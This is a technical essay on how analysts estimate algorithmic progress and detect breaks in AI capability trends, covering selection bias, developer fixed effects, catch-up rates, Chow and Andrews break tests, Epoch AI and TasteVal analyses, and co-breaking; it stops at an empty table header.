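Even a moderate relation between models' compute and the quality of their algorithms can distort the estimate of algorithmic progress. Suppose that compute grows 5x a year, algorithms improve 3x a year, and a model with ten times more compute than its contemporaries typically has algorithms that are 1.5 times better. The analyst would then estimate algorithmic progress at 2x a year instead of 3x. If the larger model's algorithms were typically 1.5 times worse, the estimate would be about 5.3x.

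ρ could be positive, because a company with the engineers to assemble an enormous dataset probably also has good training methods. It could also be negative, because a company with much better algorithms might already lead with a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a bigger one.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated results for models with the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set true progress in the use of data to 45% a year and gave laboratories algorithms of varying quality. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation between algorithm quality and log dataset size was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much quality varies between laboratories, which Whitfill had to assume, and he cautions against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously.

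Whitfill also offers a rough check on the real estimate. Controlled experiments, which train models of different sizes with the same algorithms, put the exponent on data, β, at about 0.37, while the 2024 regression put it at about 0.04. Because the rate of algorithmic progress has β in its denominator, he suggests as a first pass that the study overstated progress by a factor of about nine. He adds that the two values could differ for many reasons besides selection, and that Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data.

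The bias formula implies that selection cannot explain the whole gap. If it did, 1 + ρ would be 0.04/0.37, or about 0.11. Whitfill describes his 45% as roughly half of what the 2024 study found, so the estimate to be corrected is about 0.9 a year in natural logs. With these numbers, and with dataset growth in place of compute growth, the formula gives a negative true rate of progress unless datasets grew by less than about 12% a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts average growth in training datasets at 2.5x a year. At that rate, if selection had reduced the estimated exponent by more than about half, the formula would imply that algorithms got worse. The factor of nine is therefore better evidence that the two studies measure different things than that progress was nine times slower.

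One remedy Whitfill suggests is to run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. The other is to find an instrument, meaning something that changes how much compute laboratories use without affecting the quality of their algorithms.

### Comparing models from the same developers

Another partial remedy is to allow each developer its own level of efficiency. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated

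logit(score) = constant + γ·c + δ(period) + ν(developer) + ε(model)

The term δ captures progress shared by the whole field in each of three periods, and ν captures each developer's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. Smaller developers share group terms. The term ε is the remainder specific to each model. If a developer always has better algorithms and larger models, ν absorbs the difference and γ is unaffected. Selection can still bias γ if a developer saves its best new methods for its largest models.

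The estimate of γ is 0.79 in log-odds, so ten times more compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The period effect for the last nine months of the sample was 0.69 relative to the first year. Dividing it by γ gives 0.88 orders of magnitude, so shared progress made compute 7.5 times more productive. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, which gives an annual rate of roughly 3.5x. But the effect for the middle period was already 0.70, so the regression shows no shared progress between the middle period and the last one. The annual rate therefore averages a large gain between the first and middle periods with no gain afterward.

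The result also depends heavily on which models the regression includes. The same formula gives the following values for the other samples in the paper.

| Sample | Models | γ (log-odds per tenfold) | Period effect | Shared progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 7.5x |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 2.2x |
| Major developers, smaller training runs | 61 | 1.10 | 0.26 | 1.7x |
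| Major developers, larger training runs | 61 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 51x |

The period effects in the second and third rows are not statistically significant. Still, the sample closest to the frontier gives the lowest return to compute and by far the highest shared progress, so it's risky to apply the full-sample γ to frontier models.

In their best-known result, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute, based on the best-scoring models of the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. This percentage is a share of the level of performance, not of the improvement between the two models. It depends on the chosen starting point because log compute has no natural zero. They also report the change between the two models, which is easier to interpret. When they repeat the calculation without the models whose compute figures come from the website LifeArchitect.ai,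 DeepSeek V3 replaces GPT-4.5 as the last model.

| Contribution, in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Total stated in the paper | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Total implied by the two scores | +2.5 | +1.8 |

In the first comparison, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. This result depends on an estimate that GPT-4.5 used 10^27.6 FLOP, about 40 times the 10^26 FLOP that the largest runs have likely exceeded. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's compute, and Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the LifeArchitect.ai estimates are very uncertain. By these estimates, GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B.

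The −1.3 for the individual models suggests that the compute figure for GPT-4.5 may be too high. A value of −1.3 is equivalent to a 44-fold loss of compute efficiency relative to what the two developers' other models would predict. GPT-4.5 may really have been inefficient, but overestimating its compute would produce the same result. If its true compute were 10^26.5 and the coefficients stayed the same, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the unexplained loss would shrink from 1.3 to about 0.4. Using the γ from the larger training runs would reduce the contribution of compute to 1.7, even with the original figure for GPT-4.5.

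The second comparison avoids the LifeArchitect.ai figures, but its numbers are inconsistent. The four contributions sum to 1.2, the stated total is 2.5, and the two models' scores imply a change of 1.8. Compute's share of the improvement is therefore 125%, 60% or about 80%, depending on which total is right. Both comparisons support the claim that compute was the largest single contributor, but neither supports a share as precise as 80–90%.

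The paper also shows that algorithmic quality varies widely among models of the same date. After accounting for compute, developer and period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. The selection Whitfill describes could therefore be substantial, even within a single company. The sample also excludes reasoning models, because the data don't include the compute they use to answer questions. When Mertens and colleagues added the 10 excluded models, they found that frontier progress depended less on compute.

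Averages across models may also differ from what the best methods can achieve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the upper edge of benchmark scores at each level of pre-training compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. They fitted the edge to earlier generations and checked it against later ones. It still held on four of six benchmarks, with a coverage error below 2%, so the best scores at a given level of compute hadn't risen much. In mathematics, the edge kept rising. A single rate of algorithmic progress for all capabilities may therefore hide large differences between them.

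### Models that share a recipe

In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated each return to compute from LLaMA models that share a training recipe, which avoids differences between developers. They then calculated how far each frontier model's capability exceeded what its compute would predict, and attributed the yearly growth of that excess to algorithms.

Each of the three families contains only four models. Converted to the ECI scale, the estimates of γ are about 10 points per tenfold increase in compute for LLaMA, 11 for LLaMA 2 and 7 for LLaMA 3.1. Their average gives a central estimate of 6x a year for algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 family, which gave the 20x rate. Distillation could explain its low γ, since distilled small models would score higher than their own compute suggests and make extra compute appear to matter less. As far as they know, however,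 the small models weren't distilled.

Using the families to estimate γ largely avoids the selection problem, but it requires assuming that OpenAI or Google would get the same return from extra compute as Meta. The paper's appendix gives two alternatives that don't need this assumption and use all models with compute estimates.

The simpler approach fits a single line between capability and log compute and ignores release dates when estimating the slope. This gives a higher return to compute, 0.22 in the paper's units compared with a family average of 0.168, and algorithmic progress of only 2.7x a year at the capability frontier. The paper acknowledges that this approach is biased in favour of compute, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms.

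The other alternative, regressing on log compute and release date together, gives progress of about 20x a year, which implies a return of only about 0.12. Under Whitfill's formula, the gap between that return and the family average of 0.168 would correspond to a ρ of about −0.26, meaning that developers with more compute than their contemporaries had somewhat worse algorithms. The gap is weak evidence of selection, because errors in the compute estimates would also lower the return and the families' own estimates range from 0.12 to 0.20.

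### How quickly later models catch up

Another method avoids γ by holding capability fixed and tracking the smallest amount of training compute that has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the best-known estimate of this kind, 16x to 60x a year for 2023–2025.

The calculation uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index of benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis. For each of several score thresholds, it selects every model that reached the threshold with less training compute than any earlier model had, then fits a line to the models' log compute over time. The median rate of decline across thresholds is 16x a year. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, is 57x, which the essay rounds to 60x.

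The main objection is that the result depends on a few models trained with unusually large amounts of compute. If the first model to reach a score used more compute than it needed, the next one will look like an algorithmic breakthrough even if its methods are ordinary. In an extreme example from Ho and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Repeated every month, a fivefold reduction would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year.

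Something similar affects MIRI's average. At a threshold of 45 on the index, the record begins with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that threshold about a week later with much less estimated compute. The fitted rate for the threshold is about 30,000x a year, and leaving it out lowers the weighted average from 57x to 25x. But rerunning the whole calculation without Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the two models critics singled out, lowers the average only to 44x and leaves the median at about 16x. The objection is therefore a good reason to prefer 16x to 60x, but it doesn't lower the estimate to 3x.

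Other features of the method push the rate up. Later models can learn from the outputs of earlier ones, and reasoning models can make up for less training compute by using more on each answer. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the benchmarks in the index. And because the method looks for the lowest compute at each score, a model with underestimated compute can set a record, while one with overestimated compute usually drops out.

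Estimates of catch-up can also depend heavily on which developers are included. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers over their sample period, but nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. Neither number measures how much algorithmic progress improved the most capable models.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, reports that published estimates of catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls, range from 3x to 60x a year. The difference matters for rules based on training compute. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the requirement would fall to 10^24 in about four years at 3x a year, and in less than 14 months at 60x. Catch-up is the relevant quantity for such rules, but not for attributing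 frontier progress to compute and algorithms, because it measures how little compute others need to reproduce a result rather than how the first model achieved it.

The table lists the main estimates and the assumption that must hold for each one to measure algorithmic progress at the frontier. All intervals are 95%, and the rates for the 2024 scaling law and the developer regression were converted to yearly rates.

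| Estimate | Algorithmic progress a year | Identifying assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | about 1.6x | Gains from changing data or model size don't count |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, scaling law with time terms | 2.7x (1.8–6.3x) | Algorithms depend on the date, not on who trains the model or how large it is |
| Mertens and colleagues, all developers | about 3.5x | Developers' advantages are constant, and their larger models don't get better methods |
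| Ho and colleagues, 2025, one line through all models | 2.7x (1.1–6.5x) | Models with more compute don't have better algorithms, even when they are newer |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, LLaMA families | 6x (4x to 20x by family) | Meta's return to compute applies to every frontier developer |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, regression on compute and date | 20x (7–40x) | Among models of the same date, compute is unrelated to algorithmic quality |
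| MIRI, catch-up | 16x to 60x | The first model to reach a score used close to the least compute possible at the time |

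## Testing for a break in the capability trend

Nearly all of these estimates use one constant rate for several years of algorithmic progress, which would be misleading if the pace changed partway through. Establishing such a change, or using one to estimate γ, requires good evidence that the trend broke and a reasonably precise date for the break.

### A date fixed in advance

The simplest case is a single break at a date T that the analyst knows from outside the capability data, such as the day an export ban took effect. The regression has separate terms for a jump in level and a change in slope:

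K_t = μ + s·(t − T) + J·D_t + κ·D_t·(t − T) + e_t

D_t is 0 before T and 1 from then on. μ is the level the old trend reaches at T, and s is the old slope. J is the size of the jump, κ is the change in slope, and e is noise. After the break, capability grows by s + κ a year. Forecasts depend on whether the level or the slope changed. Three years after the break, a jump of 5 points adds 5 points, while an increase in slope of 5 points a year adds 15.

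In 1960, the economist Gregory Chow published a test of whether J and κ are both zero. The analyst fits one line to all the data, then a separate line on each side of T, and compares the residual sums of squares (RSS):

F = [(RSS_one − RSS_two) / 2] / [RSS_two / (n − 4)]

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so F measures how large the improvement is relative to the remaining noise. The 2 is the number of extra coefficients, and the 4 is the total number of coefficients in the two lines.

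Epoch AI's break analysis of the ECI provides 17 record-setting scores for an example. They run from December 2021 to November 2025 and come from an edition of the index that includes some models from before 2023. Suppose T is September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Fitting one line to the scores leaves an RSS of 237, and fitting separate lines before and after T leaves 133, so F is 5.1. This exceeds the 5% critical value of 3.8, so the test rejects a single line. The fitted jump at T is 4.7 points, and the slope rises from 8.3 to 13.5 points a year.

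That critical value is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at capability scores. People may single out even a real event, such as the release of reasoning models, because scores jumped at that time, in which case the data helped choose the date.

### Searching for the date

An analyst who doesn't know the break date can calculate the F statistic at every plausible date and keep the largest value. With ordinary critical values, this test rejects a single trend line too often, because each date tried is another chance for random variation to look like a break. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the false positive rate rises less than it would with independent tests, but the increase is still large.

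In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out critical values for the largest F statistic. If only one coefficient can change and the search skips the first and last 15% of the sample, the 5% critical value for a large sample is about 8.7, compared with 3.8 when the break date is fixed in advance. If two coefficients can change, it is about 5.9 instead of 3.0. The search has to skip the ends of the sample because a line through two or three points can fit almost perfectly by chance.

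Andrews's critical values assume a large sample and explanatory variables that don't trend, so they are only a rough guide for a regression of 17 scores on time. It is safer to simulate the test by fitting a single line, reshuffling its residuals to create thousands of artificial series with no break, and running the whole search on each one. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F exceeds that of the real series.

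Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998. For each number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimise the total RSS, subject to a minimum length for each segment. The analyst can then test one break against none, two against one, and so on, until adding a break no longer improves the fit significantly. Short series can't support many breaks. With 17 scores and at least three in every segment, there are 12 ways to place one break, 45 ways to place two and 56 ways to place three. Fitting a line to a segment of three scores leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the noise.

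Another way to choose the number of breaks is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each of a model's k parameters:

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

The model with the lowest BIC offers the best trade-off between fit and simplicity. With 17 observations, an extra parameter has to reduce the RSS by about 15% to lower the BIC. Analysts usually count a break date found by search as one parameter, although searching over many dates can fit more noise than estimating an ordinary coefficient does.

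### Breaks that look like unit roots

An undetected break can also distort the unit-root tests that come before a cointegration test. Suppose capability follows a deterministic trend of 8 points a year for two years, then 15 points a year for two more. A single line fitted to all four years is 3.5 points too high at the break and 3.5 points too low at both ends. The residuals are therefore negative throughout the middle two years, much as they might be if random shocks were accumulating. A Dickey–Fuller test that includes only one straight trend will tend to fail to reject a unit root, even though capability is stable around the broken trend.

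Perron demonstrated this problem in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989) and showed that even a very large sample doesn't solve it. He then reexamined 14 long US economic series, most of which earlier researchers had thought had unit roots. Once he allowed for a break at the 1929 crash, he could reject a unit root in 11 of them. However, Perron treated the break date as known. In 1992, Zivot and Andrews repeated the analysis, searching the data for the break date instead, and found weaker evidence against unit roots for many of the series.

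The opposite error is to mistake a unit root for a break. In the earlier example of a stochastic trend, the capability index received a random shock of about 2 points every quarter. Average growth over two successive two-year periods would then typically differ by 4 points a year, even though the process had not changed. A difference of 7 points, like the one between 8 and 15, would be less than two standard deviations from zero. If the analyst also searched for the date that made the difference largest, differences of this size would be common.

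A test for either a break or a unit root should therefore allow for the other. Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu published a trend-break test in 2009 that is valid in large samples whether or not the series has a unit root. The AI series are too short for that result to offer much assurance, so the choice between a break and a run of lasting shocks depends partly on judgement.

### The acceleration of 2024

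Epoch AI searched for the break in its 17 scores by fitting a joined line, which can change slope at the break but can't jump. It tried 5,000 break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates and chose April 8, 2024, which gave the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS). The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

Resampling the data gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points for the earlier slope, 13 to 18 for the later one, and 1.3 to 3.1 for their ratio. The interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The data therefore support an acceleration much more strongly than any particular date or size for it.

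Epoch AI compared the joined line only with a single straight line, and noted that it had not tested a smooth exponential curve. Fitting two more models to the same 17 scores gives a fuller comparison:

| Model | RSS | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 237 | 2 | 50.4 |
| Parabola | 180 | 3 | 48.6 |
| Joined lines, slope changes April 8, 2024 | 138 | 4 | 47.0 |
| Separate lines, break on September 12, 2024 | 133 | 4 | 46.3 |

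The joined line is clearly better than the straight one, with BIC odds of nearly 6 to 1 in its favour if both were equally plausible at the start. Its odds over the parabola are only about 2 to 1. The parabola has no break, and progress along it speeds up steadily from 6 points a year in late 2021 to 16 in late 2025.

The data also can't distinguish a change of slope in April (joined lines) from a jump in September (separate lines). The separate lines fit slightly better and have the lowest BIC if their break date is treated as known. If the date is counted as a searched parameter, their BIC rises to 49.1, above the parabola's. A jump in September could produce an estimated break in April, because joined lines have to start climbing before the jump to reach the higher scores after it. The estimated acceleration also depends on the model, with the slope rising by a factor of 1.85 for joined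 lines and 1.63 for separate ones.

The RSS values imply an F of about 10 for the change in slope at the April date. If Epoch AI had fixed that date in advance, the p-value would be below 0.01. When the date is chosen by searching the data, Andrews's threshold for one coefficient is roughly 9 with this much of the sample included in the search, so the result would pass only narrowly. Epoch AI also resampled the frontier scores 2,000 times and found a lower BIC for the joined line in about 80% of the samples. But those samples come from the actual scores rather than from a trend without a break, so the 80% figure doesn't show how often the method would find a break when there is none.

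There is little evidence about the earlier slope. Only six of the 17 scores come from before the April date, and three of those six, for models from December 2021 and January 2022, have 90% intervals 27 to 33 points wide. The record score also rose by about 15 points between December 2021 and March 2022, then by only 8 over the next two years, so a straight line describes progress before the break poorly.

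METR's time horizons also show an acceleration. Epoch AI estimated a 40% acceleration in October 2024 from METR's data. If horizons had been doubling every 7 months, that would shorten the doubling time to 5 months. An earlier METR estimate, which Ho and colleagues cite, found a larger change, from 7 months to 4. The agreement on direction is useful evidence, but the two series include many of the same models, so the results are not independent.

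Epoch AI's September 2026 update estimated slopes of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. It sorted models by type up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and treated every later model as a reasoning model, rather than searching for a break date. The two trend lines overlap for more than five months, so the difference in slope is between kinds of model and not strictly between two periods.

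### Comparing a break with smooth acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) makes a broader comparison, fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the log of METR's 50% time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning coding problems. One curve is a straight line, and another gives reasoning and non-reasoning models separate lines. A third uses BIC to choose between a straight line and a broken one. The other five speed up gradually and range from a line with a small logarithmic term to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

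The study compares the curves by how well they predict later models. It fits each curve to the data up to a cutoff, measures the error on models after the cutoff, then moves the cutoff forward by one observation and repeats. The main score is the average error over the six months after each cutoff. This penalises a flexible curve that fits past noise closely but forecasts badly.

On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 was faster than a single line could explain. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, and the reasoning line had a one-off jump and a slope roughly two to three times as steep. But several of the smooth curves also predicted well on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The competing curves are very similar over the recent past, but their forecasts diverge quickly.

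The winning model also benefits from hindsight. The earliest ECI cutoff is June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models came out. A forecaster then had no reason to draw a separate line for them and no data to fit one. Predicting later scores is a fair test of a curve's parameters, but it can't remove the advantage of choosing the categories after seeing how the AI models performed.

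To check stability, Epoch AI dropped one observation at a time and recorded which curve performed best. For series with daily values, it dropped blocks of 10% of the rows. The set of best-performing curves included any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this method as approximate and not a formal test, so the 5% cutoff doesn't imply the error rate of a 5% significance test.

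WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed a real break. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

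### How often a break test raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which they knew whether a break had occurred. They simulated models whose true capabilities rose along a straight line and then accelerated, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at its old pace. In a typical setup, each model took a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The method reconstructed the capabilities from the scores, fitted two connected line segments to the best models, and estimated the break date from the data. It reported an acceleration if the later slope was more than a chosen multiple of the earlier one.

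With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months. Noise affected the delay more than anything else, while the size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

The same method often reported accelerations that had not happened. In simulations with a constant slope, the false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the method detected every one, a false-alarm rate of 38% would mean that only about 40% of its alarms were correct.

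A rule based on the ratio of two slopes detects breaks quickly but also gives frequent false alarms, because a few months after a supposed break the new slope depends on very few scores. If two scores three months apart are each typically off by 1 point, the slope between them is typically off by 5.7 points a year, almost as much as the change from 8 to 15. The rule does not adjust for this error. The simulated scores also varied independently around their trend, so the false-alarm rate would probably be higher for a series with a unit root.

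On the real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose by a factor of 1.95, just short of their threshold of 2. Including models from before 2023 moved the break to mid-2024 and reduced the factor to about 1.7. They call their detection method ad hoc, recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations, and suggest borrowing stricter methods from time-series statistics.

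Breaks in the rate of algorithmic progress itself are even harder to detect. The 2024 paper on language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues included a before-and-after comparison of that rate, but it had too little data to show whether the rate had changed. The paper's interval for a single rate was already wide, and splitting the sample would make the interval for each period wider still, so the rate could have doubled without a detectable difference.

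### Counting the date as part of the uncertainty

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, followed the search procedure more fully. Their benchmark measures how well an AI system designs experiments and learns from the results. The system works on eight AI research tasks. In every run, the same separate coding agent carries out the system's experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Human experts attempted the same tasks under the same limits.

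The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and the AI system needs 10, the system's multiplier on that task is 2. The multiplier measures the system's skill as a researcher, not the compute needed to train it. A rise in it is therefore not algorithmic progress in the sense used for γ and a, though it could contribute to such progress later.

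The break test uses 17 frontier models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the F statistic for a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side. The largest value was 26.5, on December 11, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. They then ran the same search on 3,000 artificial series without a break, which gave a p-value below 0.001. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it.

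Their interval for the doubling time after the break also accounts for the search for the break date. In each of 1,000 resamples of the tasks and runs, they chose the date again before estimating the slope. They chose December 11 in only 48% of the resamples and the release date of GPT-5.4 in another 20%.

| Treatment of the break date | Doubling time after the break (95% interval) | Equivalent growth a year |
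|---|---|---|
| Fixed at December 11, 2025 | 2.3–4.8 months | 6x to 37x |
| Chosen again in each resample | 1.7–5.0 months | 5x to about 130x |

The difference looks small in months, but it more than triples the fastest growth rate in the interval while barely changing the slowest. An analyst who searched for a break date and then treated it as known would rule out far too many of the faster scenarios.

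A second measure from the same runs shows why a searched date needs its own critical values. The performance multiplier compares a system's final score with that of the best expert, regardless of how quickly each reached it. Its largest F was 7.2, also on December 11, 2025. With 17 models and a date fixed in advance, that F would give a p-value of about 0.008, and it also exceeds Andrews's large-sample threshold of 5.9. But the simulated search gave a p-value of 0.12, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend, with a doubling time of 14.6 months. Epoch AI's F of 10 for the ECI comes from a sample of the same size, so a similar simulation might make that result look less certain too.

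The two measures can disagree because they put the same runs on different scales. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose from 0.70 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose from 0.28 to 2.30. Scores often improve slowly late in a run, so a small lead in the final score can equal many hours of chip time. The break may therefore partly reflect systems reaching the scores at which the experts' own progress had slowed.

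The break in the compute multiplier held up well when Jaffe and Sherburn changed their assumptions. It remained significant in at least 91% of resamples in every check except the one that removed the two newest models, where the figure fell to 82%. Fitting lines that meet at the break, instead of two separate lines, changed the doubling time after the break only slightly, to 2.5 months.

### Judging a claimed break

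The strength of the evidence for a break depends partly on how the analyst chose its date. Ordinary critical values are appropriate if the date comes from an event such as a policy change or a factory shutdown, provided that nobody picked the event because of how capability changed afterward. If the analyst searched the data for the date, the p-value should come from a simulation that repeats the search, and the confidence intervals should allow the date to vary. If a study reports only the largest F-statistic, Andrews's critical values are a better comparison than the standard tables, but they may still be too lenient for a few dozen observations.

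The number of independent observations on each side of a possible break matters more than the total. Daily or weekly rows that only repeat the latest record are not independent observations. Several models released within a few weeks also add little information about a slope, because how precisely it can be estimated depends on how widely the release dates are spread. Simulations by Ho and colleagues suggest that an analyst who finds a break near the end of a series should wait for more releases.

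Comparing a break model with a single straight line can show only that the line is wrong. To support a break, a study should also fit at least one smooth curve, and ideally a model with a jump but no change in slope. If all these models had similar errors, the results would support an acceleration, but not a specific date that anyone could match to a cause.

Removing one model at a time, especially the earliest and latest, can also show whether a break depends on a single score. Epoch AI's September 2026 table has 18 records, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. With a break on September 12, 2024, the Chow test gives an F of 53, and the slope rises from 2.3 to 14.2 points a year. Without GPT-4, the F is only 7, and the earlier slope becomes 11.5. Most of the apparent change in slope therefore comes from GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 121 to 130. The rest of the break is mainly a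 jump of about 5 points. In the longer series that begins in 2021, the acceleration remains without GPT-4 because four earlier models still show where the old trend started.

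## Tracing a break to hardware, spending, algorithms or measurement

The date and size of the 2024 acceleration are uncertain, but the evidence for it is good enough to look for a cause. In the capability equation, the slope s equals γ(g_c + g_a). It can rise because compute grew faster (g_c), algorithms improved faster (g_a), or γ rose. A change in the benchmarks could also make progress look faster than it was.

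Timing helps to separate these causes. If cheaper hardware produced the break, price-performance must have started improving faster beforehand, because a laboratory has to buy and install chips, then train and release a model, before that model can appear in a capability series. The length of this lag is not well documented. Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, but they may buy the chips well after construction starts. The 90% interval for the capability break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so if the lag is six months to a year, the matching hardware break should fall between March 2022 and February 2024.

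### Matching breaks across series

Econometricians use the term co-breaking for breaks that match across series. Hendry and Massmann (2006), in *Co-breaking*, define it as the cancellation of shifts in average level when an analyst combines several series, much as stochastic trends cancel under cointegration. For AI, the relevant averages are growth rates, because a change in a trend's slope is a change in average growth. Write ∇ for the change at the break. If compute growth changes while γ and algorithmic progress stay the same, then:

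∇s = γ·∇g_c

Growth in capability minus γ times growth in compute then has the same average before and after the break. If γ can change too, the equation becomes:

∇s = γ_old·∇(g_c + g_a) + ∇γ·(g_c + g_a)_new

The two terms on the right can offset each other, so a steady capability trend doesn't prove that compute and algorithms kept growing at the same pace.

A combination of series that cancels a break is not evidence by itself. Hendry and Massmann show that at least one such combination always exists when there are fewer breaks than series. With capability, price-performance and a single break, an analyst can always divide the change in one series by the change in the other and call the result γ. That value is informative only if it agrees with an independent estimate of γ or also cancels a second break.

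Cointegration tests can also help, because the possible causes affect the long-run relation between capability and compute differently. A surge in compute, whether from cheaper chips or bigger budgets, moves both series without changing the relation. Faster algorithmic progress steepens the relation's time trend, and a change in γ alters the slope on compute.

The standard test assumes that these coefficients never change. Gregory and Hansen (1992), in *Residual-based Tests For Cointegration In Models With Regime Shifts*, found in simulations that its power falls sharply when they do. They proposed a test that allows one shift at an unknown date. The most general version comes from Gregory and Hansen (1996), in *Tests for Cointegration in Models with Regime and Trend Shifts*. In the notation used here, it is:

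K_t = μ₁ + μ₂D_t + δ₁t + δ₂tD_t + γ₁c_t + γ₂c_tD_t + e_t

μ₂, δ₂ and γ₂ measure the changes in level, time trend and return to compute once D_t switches from 0 to 1. The analyst fits this equation for every break date in the middle 70% of the sample, runs a Dickey–Fuller test on each set of residuals, and keeps the most negative statistic. With one explanatory variable, the 5% critical value in a large sample is −5.50. The ordinary test without a trend needs only about −3.2 with 100 observations.

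A significant result would not prove that the relation shifted, because the null hypothesis is no cointegration and the test can also reject it when the relation never changed. Gregory and Hansen therefore recommend a further test whose null hypothesis is stable cointegration. They simulated their critical values with samples of 50 to 300 observations, but the capability and chip-price series share only 12 quarters, or two observations for each coefficient in the equation.

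The tests in *Cointegration by Parts* look for relations that hold during only part of a sample by keeping the equation fixed and searching over different windows of time. When applied to sea level and surface temperature from 1880 to 2019, the most flexible test found the strongest evidence of cointegration from 1947 to 1967, just after a wartime change in how people measured sea temperature. A change in measurement can therefore affect where such a test finds a relation, which is also a concern with benchmark scores.

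### How much had to change in 2024

On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, the frontier rose 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 afterwards. Dividing these slopes by γ gives the growth of effective compute. With γ at 0.168 per natural-log unit, the average for the three LLaMA families, effective compute grew about 8x a year before the break and 60x afterwards. The break therefore multiplied the yearly growth factor by exp(0.337/0.168), or about 7.4. This multiplier is about 5 with γ at 0.20, the highest of the three family estimates, and about 17 with γ at 0.12, the lowest.

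The table shows how much each quantity would have to change to explain the whole break by itself, with γ starting at 0.168.

| Quantity | Before the break | Needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.36x a year | 10x a year |
| Training compute | 5x a year | 37x a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.6x a year | 12x a year |
| Return to compute (γ) | 0.168 | 0.33 |

The starting rate for hardware is the 16-bit supercomputer estimate by Pilz and colleagues. The rate for training compute is Epoch AI's long-run trend, and the rate for algorithms is the 8x divided by 5x.

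These requirements also depend on the shape of the break. Separate lines with a break in September 2024 fitted the ECI about as well as joined lines with a break in April. The separate lines imply a jump of 4.7 points and an increase in slope of 5.2 points a year. At the same γ, about 9.3 ECI points per tenfold increase in effective compute, the jump is equivalent to a one-off 3.2x gain in effective compute. The yearly growth factor would then have to be multiplied by 3.6 instead of 7.4.

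### Why hardware prices don't fit

The figures below come from Epoch AI's data on chip sales, summed over all the chips sold in each quarter. Performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar | Computing power bought (2023 Q1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
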